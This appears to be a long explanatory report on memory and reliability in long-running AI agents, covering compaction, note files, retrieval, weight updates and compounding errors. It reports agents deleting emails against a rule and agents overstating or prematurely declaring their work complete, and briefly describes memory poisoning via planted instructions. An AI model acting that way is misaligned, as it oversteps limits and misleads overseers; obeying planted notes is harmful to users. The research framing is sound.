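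A small case study in the same paper does test dependent tasks. An agent added a function to the Linux kernel, then had to make the function's output available through a system file. Compaction between the two tasks kept a description of the function but lost the structural detail needed to connect it, so the agent had to explore the code again. With structured eviction, the agent still had that detail. Both versions completed this step but later struggled to set up an emulator, and the agent using structured eviction got stuck in a loop until a person helped. With one run per method, the case shows how compaction can force an agent to repeat work, but it can't reliably measure the advantage of structured eviction.

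In the main Memex experiment, training raised an agent's success on a modified set of text-based household tasks from 24.2% to 85.6%. The agent had access to the archive both before and after training, and no version was tested with summaries alone. The setup also made the archive necessary by letting the agent look around only once and cutting its summaries to 300 tokens. After training, the agent read from the archive six or seven times per task instead of once. The experiment shows that a fairly small model can learn to use an indexed archive, but not how much the archive adds to a good summary.

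*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares more methods. Its system keeps a short record of progress and stores all earlier results. At each step, a small separate model selects the fragments that the agent seems to need. In one example, it puts account details from step 9 back into the prompt at step 33, when the agent has to make payments. The table gives success rates on 168 AppWorld tasks, which are everyday tasks across several applications. ACON (2025) optimises the prompts used to compress the history, and SWE-Pruner uses an external model to remove material.

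| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.5% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Last five steps | 42.9% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| ACON | 70.2% | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| SWE-Pruner | 79.2% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| CarryOn | 79.8% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

A well-chosen extract can clearly outperform the full history, as one would expect from context rot, although some full-history runs may have failed only because they exceeded the input limit. ACON helped Claude a great deal but lowered the other two models' scores. Its prompts had been optimised with Claude, so a compression method that suits one model may not suit another. CarryOn's selector worked with all three models, but Li and colleagues had trained it on successful runs from the same benchmarks, so its lead may shrink on unfamiliar tasks.

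### Keeping rules in the window

The simplest remedy for lost rules is to restate them after every compaction. In the inbox test, restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions the agent broke the rule while it was in context, so restoring the text solves only part of the problem. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, a harness that reinserted the ten facts delivered all of them after each of 138 compactions.

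To keep users' lasting instructions from being lost in summaries, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to read only the user's messages, copy any such instructions into a separate list and attach the list to each summary. The model captured 90 to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93 and 96%. Asking the summarising model to pay special attention to constraints was much less effective, and its summaries of ordinary chat transcripts still kept less than 40% of them.

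Users can improve retention a little by repeating a rule or marking it as important, which raised it from 24% to 38% for one summarising model. Compacting earlier also seems to help, since retention reached about 90% on agent transcripts of 10,000 tokens. But a history of 100,000 tokens would then need about ten compactions instead of one. Under the simple model, a rule would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten, about the same as the 36% retention that the best open-weight summariser achieved in one pass over agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens.

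A separate list avoids this trade-off because the harness copies it word for word, however often it compacts the rest. But in the list that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, entries are only ever added. Over three months of work on the login system, the list would keep growing. If the company later allowed database restarts at lunchtime, it would contain both the old rule and the new one.

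## Can notes, databases or changed weights serve as an agent's memory?

A list of lasting instructions that the harness copies into every prompt is a very small external memory, and it works because it is short enough to load whole. Three months of work on the login system would also produce error logs, repairs, decisions and promises to colleagues. These are far too long to fit in a prompt, so the system must store them and load a few at a time. According to Chen and colleagues, information can persist in the context window, an external store or the model's weights. Deployed agents mostly rely on external stores because their weights normally stay fixed.

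### From an event to a remembered fact

Suppose the agent restarts the login service in the first week and finds that this signs out every customer. In the ninth week, the service runs short of memory, and a restart looks like the obvious fix. The earlier discovery helps only if five steps succeed.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent records that a restart signs customers out | It records only the repair it was working on |
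| Storing | The note keeps its detail for eight weeks | A clean-up shortens it to "restarted the service" |
| Noticing | The agent realises that it should look something up | It restarts the service without searching |
| Finding | The search returns the note | The agent searches for "out of memory", which the note doesn't mention |
| Trusting | The agent judges correctly whether the note still holds | It ignores a correct note or follows an outdated one |

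If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed 77% of the time. At 90% per step, all five succeed 59% of the time. The steps aren't fully independent, since a clearly written note is easier both to find and to trust. Even so, a good database alone doesn't give an agent a good memory.

Writing to memory, like compaction, is difficult because the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, give the example of a system that shortens a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences". If someone later asks whether a snack is safe, the stored summary lacks the information needed to answer. Disk space is cheap, so a system could avoid the choice by keeping everything, but then it has more to search through. Fox and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between preserving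 detail and being able to find it.

Even an excellent search tool doesn't help an agent that fails to use it. A harness can retrieve memories automatically or let the model decide when to search, and two influential designs from 2023 took different approaches.

### MemGPT and Generative Agents

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrowed an idea from operating systems, which let programs use more memory than a computer physically has by moving data between fast memory and disk. In MemGPT the context window corresponds to the fast memory, and a record of past messages and a searchable archive are kept outside it. The harness warns the model when the window is nearly full. The model calls functions to save information, edit a few notes that always stay in the window, or search for older material, so it has to notice when it needs something that is no longer in the window.

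Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, made retrieval automatic. They simulated a small town with 25 characters, each with a growing list of observations in plain English. When a character had to react to a situation, the software scored its stored memories and put the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of hours of game time since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it stores the memory, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Relevance is the similarity between the memory's embedding and that of the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software rescales all three values to between 0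 and 1, then adds them with equal weight.

Before rescaling, the recency score falls to 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after a month. After eight weeks, the note about restarting the login service would score almost nothing for recency. It would reach the prompt only if the model had rated it highly important in the first week, or if it closely resembled a problem about running out of memory. With automatic retrieval, the agent doesn't have to notice that it should search, but retrieval favours memories that resemble the present situation and may miss a useful warning that doesn't.

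The characters made some mistakes because the software retrieved only part of what they needed to remember. One of them, asked about a Valentine's Day party, was unsure whether it would happen but remembered planning to discuss the local election there. The software had retrieved the memory of his plan but not the memory of the invitation.

### Handing a project to the next run

Most agents on long projects use simpler tools than these, mainly ordinary files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The company asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of its claude.ai website over many context windows.

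With a short request and ordinary compaction, the agents failed in two main ways. They tried to build too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The agent in the next run then had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the basic application to work again. Later in the project, an agent would see that many features existed and declare the job done too early.

Anthropic changed the procedure by giving the first run a special prompt. Instead of building the website, this run prepared materials for its successors:

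- **A feature list** with more than 200 entries, such as opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a response. Each entry has test steps and a field that shows whether the feature passes, initially set to "false".
- **A progress file**, in which each run records what it did.
- **A version history** in git, a program that stores successive versions of the code with a description of each change and can restore earlier ones.
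- **A start script** that launches the application for testing.

Every later run begins with the same routine. In Anthropic's sample session, the agent checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file and the feature list, and looks at the last 20 entries in the version history. It then launches the application and checks that the basic functions work, for example by sending a chat message in a browser. It chooses an unfinished feature only after these checks. Before the run ends, it saves the code to git with a description and updates the progress file.

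The browser check addresses trust, the last step in the memory cycle. If the previous run broke the chat window but recorded a success, the new run can find the fault before building on it. The feature list makes it harder for a run to declare the work finished too early, because it shows which items remain. The instructions allow agents to change only the field that records a pass. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown text file. JSON doesn't prevent such edits, as the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) notes in its account of the method.

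A new run can recover only what earlier runs left behind. Suppose an agent spends two hours on a new way to load old messages, finds it too slow and deletes the code before saving it to git. If the agent doesn't record this in the progress file, it may try the same idea in the next run. The next run also has no access to a suspicion that never led to a test, or to the reason for an odd line of code that nobody explained. A stored transcript might contain the missing reasoning, but the opening routine doesn't load it.

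The records can also be wrong. Without explicit instructions to test in a browser, Claude often marked features as complete after narrower checks that missed faults. Browser tests helped a great deal. However, the testing tool couldn't show Claude the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that used those windows tended to have more bugs.

A later Anthropic post gives another reason to be cautious about an agent's notes on its own work. Agents tended to praise their results confidently even when a person could see that they were mediocre. Anthropic had a separate agent use the finished application and check it against criteria agreed beforehand. In early runs, this evaluator found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway, and its judgements seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt.

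The later post also shows that the best handover depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit, so Anthropic cleared the window and started a new agent from notes. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's 2025 post describes a working method but gives no success rates with and without the progress file and feature list, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes.

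### Searching a complete log

Fox and colleagues directly measured how much a stored record contributes to an agent's performance. In their system, PRO-LONG, the harness adds every action and its result to a log, which the agent searches by text or with Python programs it writes. They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players aren't given the rules. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out by experiment what its moves do. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

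The comparison agent had the same model and tools and could save its own notes, but had no automatic log. With 500 actions per game, the log raised average scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers also tested erasing the agent's own files after every call.

| GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3 | Own files kept | Own files erased after every call |
|---|---|---|
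| Without the log | 24.0% | 19.9% |
| With the log | 41.2% | 40.7% |

The agent's notes helped when they were its only external record, but added almost nothing when it also had a complete log. But having the log was not enough. An agent that could only read the log's files scored 23.1%, about the same as an agent with all its tools but no log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. With Python, an agent could replay hundreds of recorded moves through its own model of a game and check whether the predicted boards matched the real ones.

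A good log also made the size of the context window less important. When the researchers triggered compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, a slight increase that was within the margin of error. The agent without the log did worse as its window shrank.

How much the log helped depended on what the current board showed. In a maze game where the agent controls two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In games where the board showed nearly everything that mattered, as in the chess example, the agent did well with or without the log.

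Each agent played five games in a row of NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent, as a test of memory across attempts. PRO-LONG kept its log from one game to the next. Scores estimate how often a human player who got that far would go on to win. After one game, the log gave only a modest advantage. After five, agents' best scores averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it for GPT-5.6, and 11.3% with it and 5.1% without it for Kimi K3. All five games used the same random seed, so an agent may have gained partly by remembering this particular dungeon and partly by learning to play better.

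A saved transcript gave no clear advantage in the tests by Salle and colleagues, where the agents' work was on disk. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, no file contains the rules of the game, so the agent has to reconstruct them from its history. The game logs are also unusually easy to search, because every entry has the same format and records exactly what happened. A three-month project would produce emails, half-finished code and remarks by colleagues, which a short Python program can't analyse as easily.

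### Summaries with a way back to the source

TierMem, a system by Zhu and colleagues, stores a complete record of the history along with short summaries. It divides the history into pages of about 1,000 tokens and links the summaries to those pages. To answer a question, the system first retrieves summaries, and a small model called the router checks whether they are sufficient. If not, the system opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the record.

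They tested TierMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, with GPT-4.1-mini as the main model.

| TierMem version | Accuracy on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% |
| Router chooses | 85.1% |
| Original record every time | 87.3% |

Most of the loss from summaries was therefore recoverable. The version with the router took 6.8 seconds per question instead of 17.2. Zhu and colleagues also report 54% fewer input tokens, but this leaves out the router's input tokens. Including them reduces the saving to about 46%.

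The remaining errors show how hard it is for a system to notice when its summaries are inadequate. The router sent 39% of questions to the original record, but caught only 71.7% of the cases in which the summaries were inadequate and the record would have helped. In the rest, the answer was in storage but the system didn't look for it. The links made searching more reliable, raising accuracy on the questions sent to the original record from 77.5% to 81.7%.

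Four other summary-based systems failed on 14.7% to 23.3% of LoCoMo questions because the necessary evidence was missing. Mem0, one of the four, went from 23.3% on LoCoMo to 29.6% on LongMemEval, where the relevant information is spread over longer histories and may change. Both benchmarks give the system a question to answer, but an agent in the middle of a repair has to come up with the question itself before any of these systems can help.

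Hsu, Kuang and colleagues (*Organize then Retrieve*, 2026) arranged notes in folders, with links to the original record. One agent files the notes, and another is trained to move through the folders and select what the main agent needs. On long conversations, their system used at most 22.17% of the tokens that competing methods used.

To improve the filing, Hsu and colleagues gave the filing agent written advice based on two kinds of failure. In the first, an agent succeeds with the full history but fails with the organised notes, probably because the filing removed something important. In the second, it fails with the full history but succeeds with the notes, probably because the filing removed misleading or excessive material. The main model's weights stayed unchanged.

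### Crowded stores and bad notes

The right note gets harder to find as unrelated notes accumulate, even if it is still stored and its text is unchanged. Suppose a harness loads the ten notes that best match a problem, and each unrelated note has a 1% chance of ranking above the right one. With 100 unrelated notes, the right one almost certainly makes the top ten. The chance falls to about 97% with 500, 46% with 1,000 and less than 1% with 2,000.

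Real stores are less regular, because an agent is more likely to confuse notes about similar jobs than notes about different ones. *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, while booking a flight, retrieves steps for booking a hotel, which resemble what it needs but belong to a different procedure. Searching only the current project's notes would prevent some of these errors, but the agent would miss any useful lesson from another project.

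Other notes become false with time. After the company lifts its ban on lunchtime restarts, for example, a search could still return the old rule. Ding and colleagues describe how an old summary can override newer evidence because it matches the search better. Dates help if the agent checks them, but the newest note isn't always right, and some old ones remain binding. A safer record would mark the ban as replaced and link to the person's message that lifted it.

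Some notes are wrong from the start. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault may store the diagnosis as a fact, and in later runs it will read the diagnosis without the doubtful reasoning behind it. An agent may also store a procedure that worked once as a general method and apply it where it doesn't fit.

An attacker can plant a note, for instance by putting instructions in a document that the agent reads and summarises. The note may have no effect until weeks later, when a related task brings it into the prompt. By then the attacker's document is no longer in the context, so a filter that examines only new messages will find nothing suspicious. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary derived from a record may stay in use after someone deletes the record itself.

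The general defence is to record where each note came from, when, and what it is allowed to influence. An agent might treat a sentence copied from a web page as evidence, but never as permission to delete an account. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on persistent agents and found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling or undoing its effects. Developers have automated some of this upkeep. Anthropic has a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes in it.

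### Why deployed models don't learn from their work

An agent with excellent notes still uses the same model in its ninth week as in its first. To change the model, software would have to adjust its weights. In training, it compares the model's output with a desired result and calculates an error, called the loss. It then finds how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it:

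new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of these effects. In normal use, the software doesn't calculate a loss, so the weights don't change, even if the agent does the job badly.

Developers could train a model on its agents' transcripts every night, but this raises practical problems. One set of weights usually serves many customers, so a lesson from one company's login system would change the model for everyone and might reveal private details. Giving each customer a separate copy avoids this but takes a lot of computer memory. Developers can reduce the memory needed by training a small add-on for each customer, called an adapter, and leaving the main weights fixed.

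It is also hard to know what the model should learn. A transcript rarely comes with a correct solution, and training on a mistaken diagnosis would make the model more likely to repeat it. Each update would change the model slightly, so the developer would have to test it again for errors and unsafe behaviour.

Training a network on something new can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Suppose a model has two weights, both 1, and an old task requires them to add up to 2. A new task requires the first weight to be 3. Its loss depends only on that weight, so training raises it to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The sum is now 4, and the model fails the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both tasks, but the new examples contained no information about the old one, so training on them did not move the second weight to −1.

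In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained small neural networks on sums involving 1, then on sums involving 2, and the networks quickly forgot the first set. Language models have the same problem because, although they have billions of weights, many skills share them. Developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay, or by restricting which weights can change.

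### What changing the weights has achieved

Updating only some of a model's weights can let it learn new facts while forgetting less. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught language models new facts, then tested them on general questions. Scores fell by 89% when training changed all the weights and by 71% when it used an adapter. When the researchers updated only the memory slots that the new facts used unusually heavily, scores fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. The method requires a model built with such slots, and answering factual questions is much simpler than running a project.

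In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model read a passage, wrote out its implications and then trained on them. It learned by trial and error what kind of training material was useful. When it later answered questions without seeing the passage, it scored 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Better training material did not solve forgetting, however, because the model did worse on earlier passages as it studied more of them.

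Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it processes a particular input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) used it in place of full attention, so that a model with 3 billion weights stored what it read partly in its weights. The model's text predictions improved with longer context in the same way as those of a model with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. However, it was much worse at retrieving a specific detail planted in the text. The changed weights seem to hold a compressed version of the text, which helps the model predict what comes next but can lose exact details such as an error code. The changes also apply only to the current text, so they don't build up into experience over months.

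Wu and colleagues compared weights and notes more directly. They tested SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Some methods trained the model's weights on experience, while others stored experience in an external memory and retrieved it.

| Method | Score on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.96 |
| Training on examples | 32.36 |
| Three retrieval memories | 32.80 to 40.50 |
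| Training by trial and error (GRPO) | 55.35 |
| ActiveMem | 73.26 |

Retrieved experience roughly doubled the model's score and did at least as well as training on examples. Training by trial and error did considerably better than either. ActiveMem, the researchers' own system, scored highest. It leaves the language model's weights fixed and trains a separate small network to organise past experience and feed it to the model as vectors instead of words. Its success complicates the choice between notes and changed weights, because the weights it changes are in the memory system.

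These results come from a small model. A leading model can make better use of written instructions, and might gain less from training on household tasks because it already does them well. The training was also aimed at a known kind of task, so the results don't show that an agent could safely retrain itself on whatever happened to it that week.

### Can notes replace such learning?

Notes have clear advantages over changed weights for storing facts, decisions and commitments. A note about lunchtime restarts takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, and a person can inspect, correct or delete it. Removing the same rule from trained weights is much harder, because no single weight contains it. Adding a note doesn't damage the model's other abilities, although too many notes can distract it.

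Notes can also store some skills. In PRO-LONG's two-block maze, the agent wrote a program that reproduced the rules of the game and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. A later run could use this program instead of relearning the rules. The NetHack results suggest that even a plain record of failures can improve later attempts without changing the weights.

The opposing argument starts from skills that people have but can't fully describe. Reading a book about cycling doesn't teach a beginner to ride, and an experienced engineer may recognise an unhealthy server from a pattern in its logs that she couldn't put into rules. Training can adjust thousands of small tendencies without anyone naming them. It also makes the skill available in every call, whereas an agent has to find its notes, use tokens to read them and then act on them correctly. In the inbox test, agents sometimes deleted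 emails even when the rule against it was in their context.

Anthropic's work on website design falls between the two positions. Judging whether a page looks good is a typical skill that is hard to put into words. The company wrote four criteria, including originality and craft, and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. Designs improved noticeably, so written guidance conveyed a good part of the skill. However, a phrase about "museum quality" unintentionally pushed the designs towards a similar look. The evaluator for complete applications still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features after repeated changes to its instructions.

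Whether notes can replace weight updates depends largely on what the model can already do. If it can recognise an unhealthy server once someone tells it what to look for, a note may be enough. If it can't distinguish the relevant patterns however carefully someone describes them, it needs training or a tool that detects them. Nobody has yet compared notes and weight updates on the same real project over several months, so it's unclear how often each case arises.

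An agent on the login job would mostly need knowledge that notes hold well, such as what it has tried, what the company forbids and when the certificate expires. Notes can also be used with a new model. If the developer releases one halfway through the three months, the harness can give it the same files, while an adapter trained for the old model's weights would generally have to be retrained.

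## Do accumulated errors or drifting goals end long tasks?

An agent with excellent notes can still run a wrong command, misread a log or drift into work nobody asked for. At one step a minute, a month of continuous work takes about 43,000 steps, and the agent can go wrong at any of them.

### When a single error is fatal

In the simplest model, an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, and any error ruins the task. As with a detail that has to survive n summaries, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set pⁿ to 0.5 and solve for n:

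n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 or 0.99 gives the length for a higher success rate.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

To have an even chance of getting through the month, the agent could make only one error in about 62,000 steps.

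Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same formula, a small gain in accuracy can greatly extend the tasks an agent can complete. If an agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, its score on a single-step test rises by half a percentage point, which looks like stagnation. But the length of task it can complete half the time doubles, from 69 steps to 138.

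Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with time. He used results from the research organisation METR, which measures how long people need for a set of tasks and how often agents succeed at them. Ord assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of success then halves over a fixed period, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

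S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the length of task the agent completes half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

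METR's measurements didn't quite fit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant risk predicts about three times. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after a reanalysis of METR's data. The new formula has one more number, k:

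S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and this difference has a large effect far from the 50% horizon.

| | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | At twice the horizon | At ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (k = 1) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| AI agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 35% | 6% |
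| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 41% | 20% |

Ord warns that the extremes are very uncertain. A different curve fits the same data slightly better and makes the 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

### Does the risk really fall as a task goes on?

If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, the cause may be the mix of tasks rather than the agent. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. The average risk in the first hour is 30%. By the fourth hour the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is only 16%, even though the risk for each task hasn't changed.

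Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves can't separate these explanations, and suggests running agents on the same task more than once. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a comparable two-hour task. The longer task would have to be more than two hours long to have the same success rate if the risk falls during a task, and less than two hours long if it rises.

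When Zhao compared runs from different batches in METR's older data, the estimates for all five frontier models were below two, which is evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which can't be confirmed from METR's data. The result might only mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty, so that an agent always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others.

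So it isn't clear from horizon data whether agents become more or less reliable as they work. Experiments that score every step can test this more directly.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p.

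Context rot might explain the fall. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, though larger models lost almost no accuracy. But the more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made next, and larger models did this too. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue text in a likely way, since the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

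Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, did not show the effect in this experiment. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Training that rewards success may have weakened the tendency to continue the pattern of earlier answers, or it may have helped that the harness removed the models' earlier reasoning from the prompt.

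However, reasoning doesn't improve recovery on every kind of problem. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. Those are single questions, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would recover from a mistake it made two days earlier.

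Something like self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agents and judged that repeating earlier mistakes contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA's research questions, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on ALFWorld's household tasks. They concede that these judgements are subjective. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that more than 75% of seven open-weight models' wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions repeated a mistake already in the context.

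*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how a model responds to one wrong value in its history. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, numbered each record in a 400-record ledger and made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one number in the model's history to a value ten too high, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

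The wrong count persisted because nothing in the model's input contradicted it. An agent on the login job could work from a wrong diagnosis for weeks for the same reason. Serval's reminders worked because an outside program had the right answer, and a real project may have no such program.

Newer models still do worse on longer chains of dependent steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which each stage must cause the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra's score was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The same model's score fell least in the Codex harness, so the decline evidently depends on the harness as well as the model.

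### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that avoided compounding errors almost completely. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

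MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system samples each move repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because errors were far more common in long answers.

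If the model is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins by a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives roughly a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. With p = 0.99, the chance drops to 34%, but a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical on very long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

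Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one and different calls rarely make the same mistake. In a preliminary test, two independent runs over 10,000 moves never went wrong on the same move. But in the full puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting before an answer had a large enough lead.

The puzzle also suits this method unusually well, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, as in the chess example. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether a system can carry out clear instructions. An agent investigating slow logins has to decide what its steps are, and several different next steps may be reasonable, so it couldn't determine which to take by counting identical answers.

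Voting helped much less in the running-total task, where Sinha and colleagues had a Gemma model attempt each turn several times and took the majority answer. One likely reason is that every attempt started from the same history, including its earlier errors. Each call in MAKER instead receives only a short position that has already been checked.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER in a more general theory, where agents that check one another's small claims can keep errors from accumulating over a long chain. The theory covers cases where checks are either sound or absent, but not debates in which one agent confidently persuades the others of something false.

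### Why checking and repair change the curve

Most tasks don't end at the first mistake. If an agent errs in a share e of its steps and a check finds and fixes a share c of those errors, lasting errors occur at a rate of e × (1 − c) per step. Without checks, an agent that errs in 1% of steps has a 50% chance of making a lasting error within about 69 steps. That rises to about 693 steps if checks fix 90% of errors, and to about 6,930 if they fix 99%. A test suite that lets the agent fix 90% of its errors can therefore extend a task as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many.

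Programming suits this approach because tests can reveal many errors and a version history lets an agent undo them. The agent can also try a new login timeout on a copy of the system first. But it can't take back an email telling every customer to change their password, and it may have no reliable way to test its explanation for last week's fault.

Agents are much worse at finding errors without an outside test. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn. Gemma models did better at first but soon filled their context windows with the extra work, while the Qwen reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people marked the first serious mistake in agents' runs of 20 to 200 steps. The mistakes that started a failure were mainly errors of reasoning and planning,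 and current models couldn't reliably find them. A bad plan can be harder to notice than a crash because each of its steps can work as intended.

Showing the model only its most recent turns helped in the running-total task, but deleting mistakes from the history can also make an agent more likely to repeat them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that had just made a failed tool call, and found that deleting the call before a retry made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. The deletion restored the same text that had led to the mistake, and the model responded to it in the same way. Replacing the call with a short description of the error stopped exact repeats. A follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), found that the description worked less well for moves that a model strongly preferred, and that keeping the full record of the failed move was better at preventing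 those.

Deleting the record of a mistake also leaves its effects in place. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) concerns this mismatch between the record and the environment. If an agent has deleted a configuration file and the harness removes that step from the transcript, the model's next call contains no sign that the file is missing. It is safer to restore the file and the history together, or to keep a note of what happened.

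The chance of a perfect run is often the wrong measure for an open-ended goal. Suppose the agent causes or misses a login fault once every ten days on average, and repairs each one in two hours. It has about a 0.01% chance of getting through three months without a fault, but customers can log in 99.2% of the time, which might satisfy the company. The same record would be unacceptable if one of the faults permanently deleted customers' accounts.

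### Drift and the failures that resemble it

In goal drift, an agent gradually shifts to the wrong work even though its instructions have not changed. This can happen even when it carries out every step correctly. Several other failures look similar from outside but need different fixes.

| Failure | What happens in the login job | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A summary omits the job, and the agent starts on the home page | Restoring the instruction brings the agent back |
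| Competing instructions | A colleague asks for a new home page, and the agent complies | Withdrawing the request brings the agent back |
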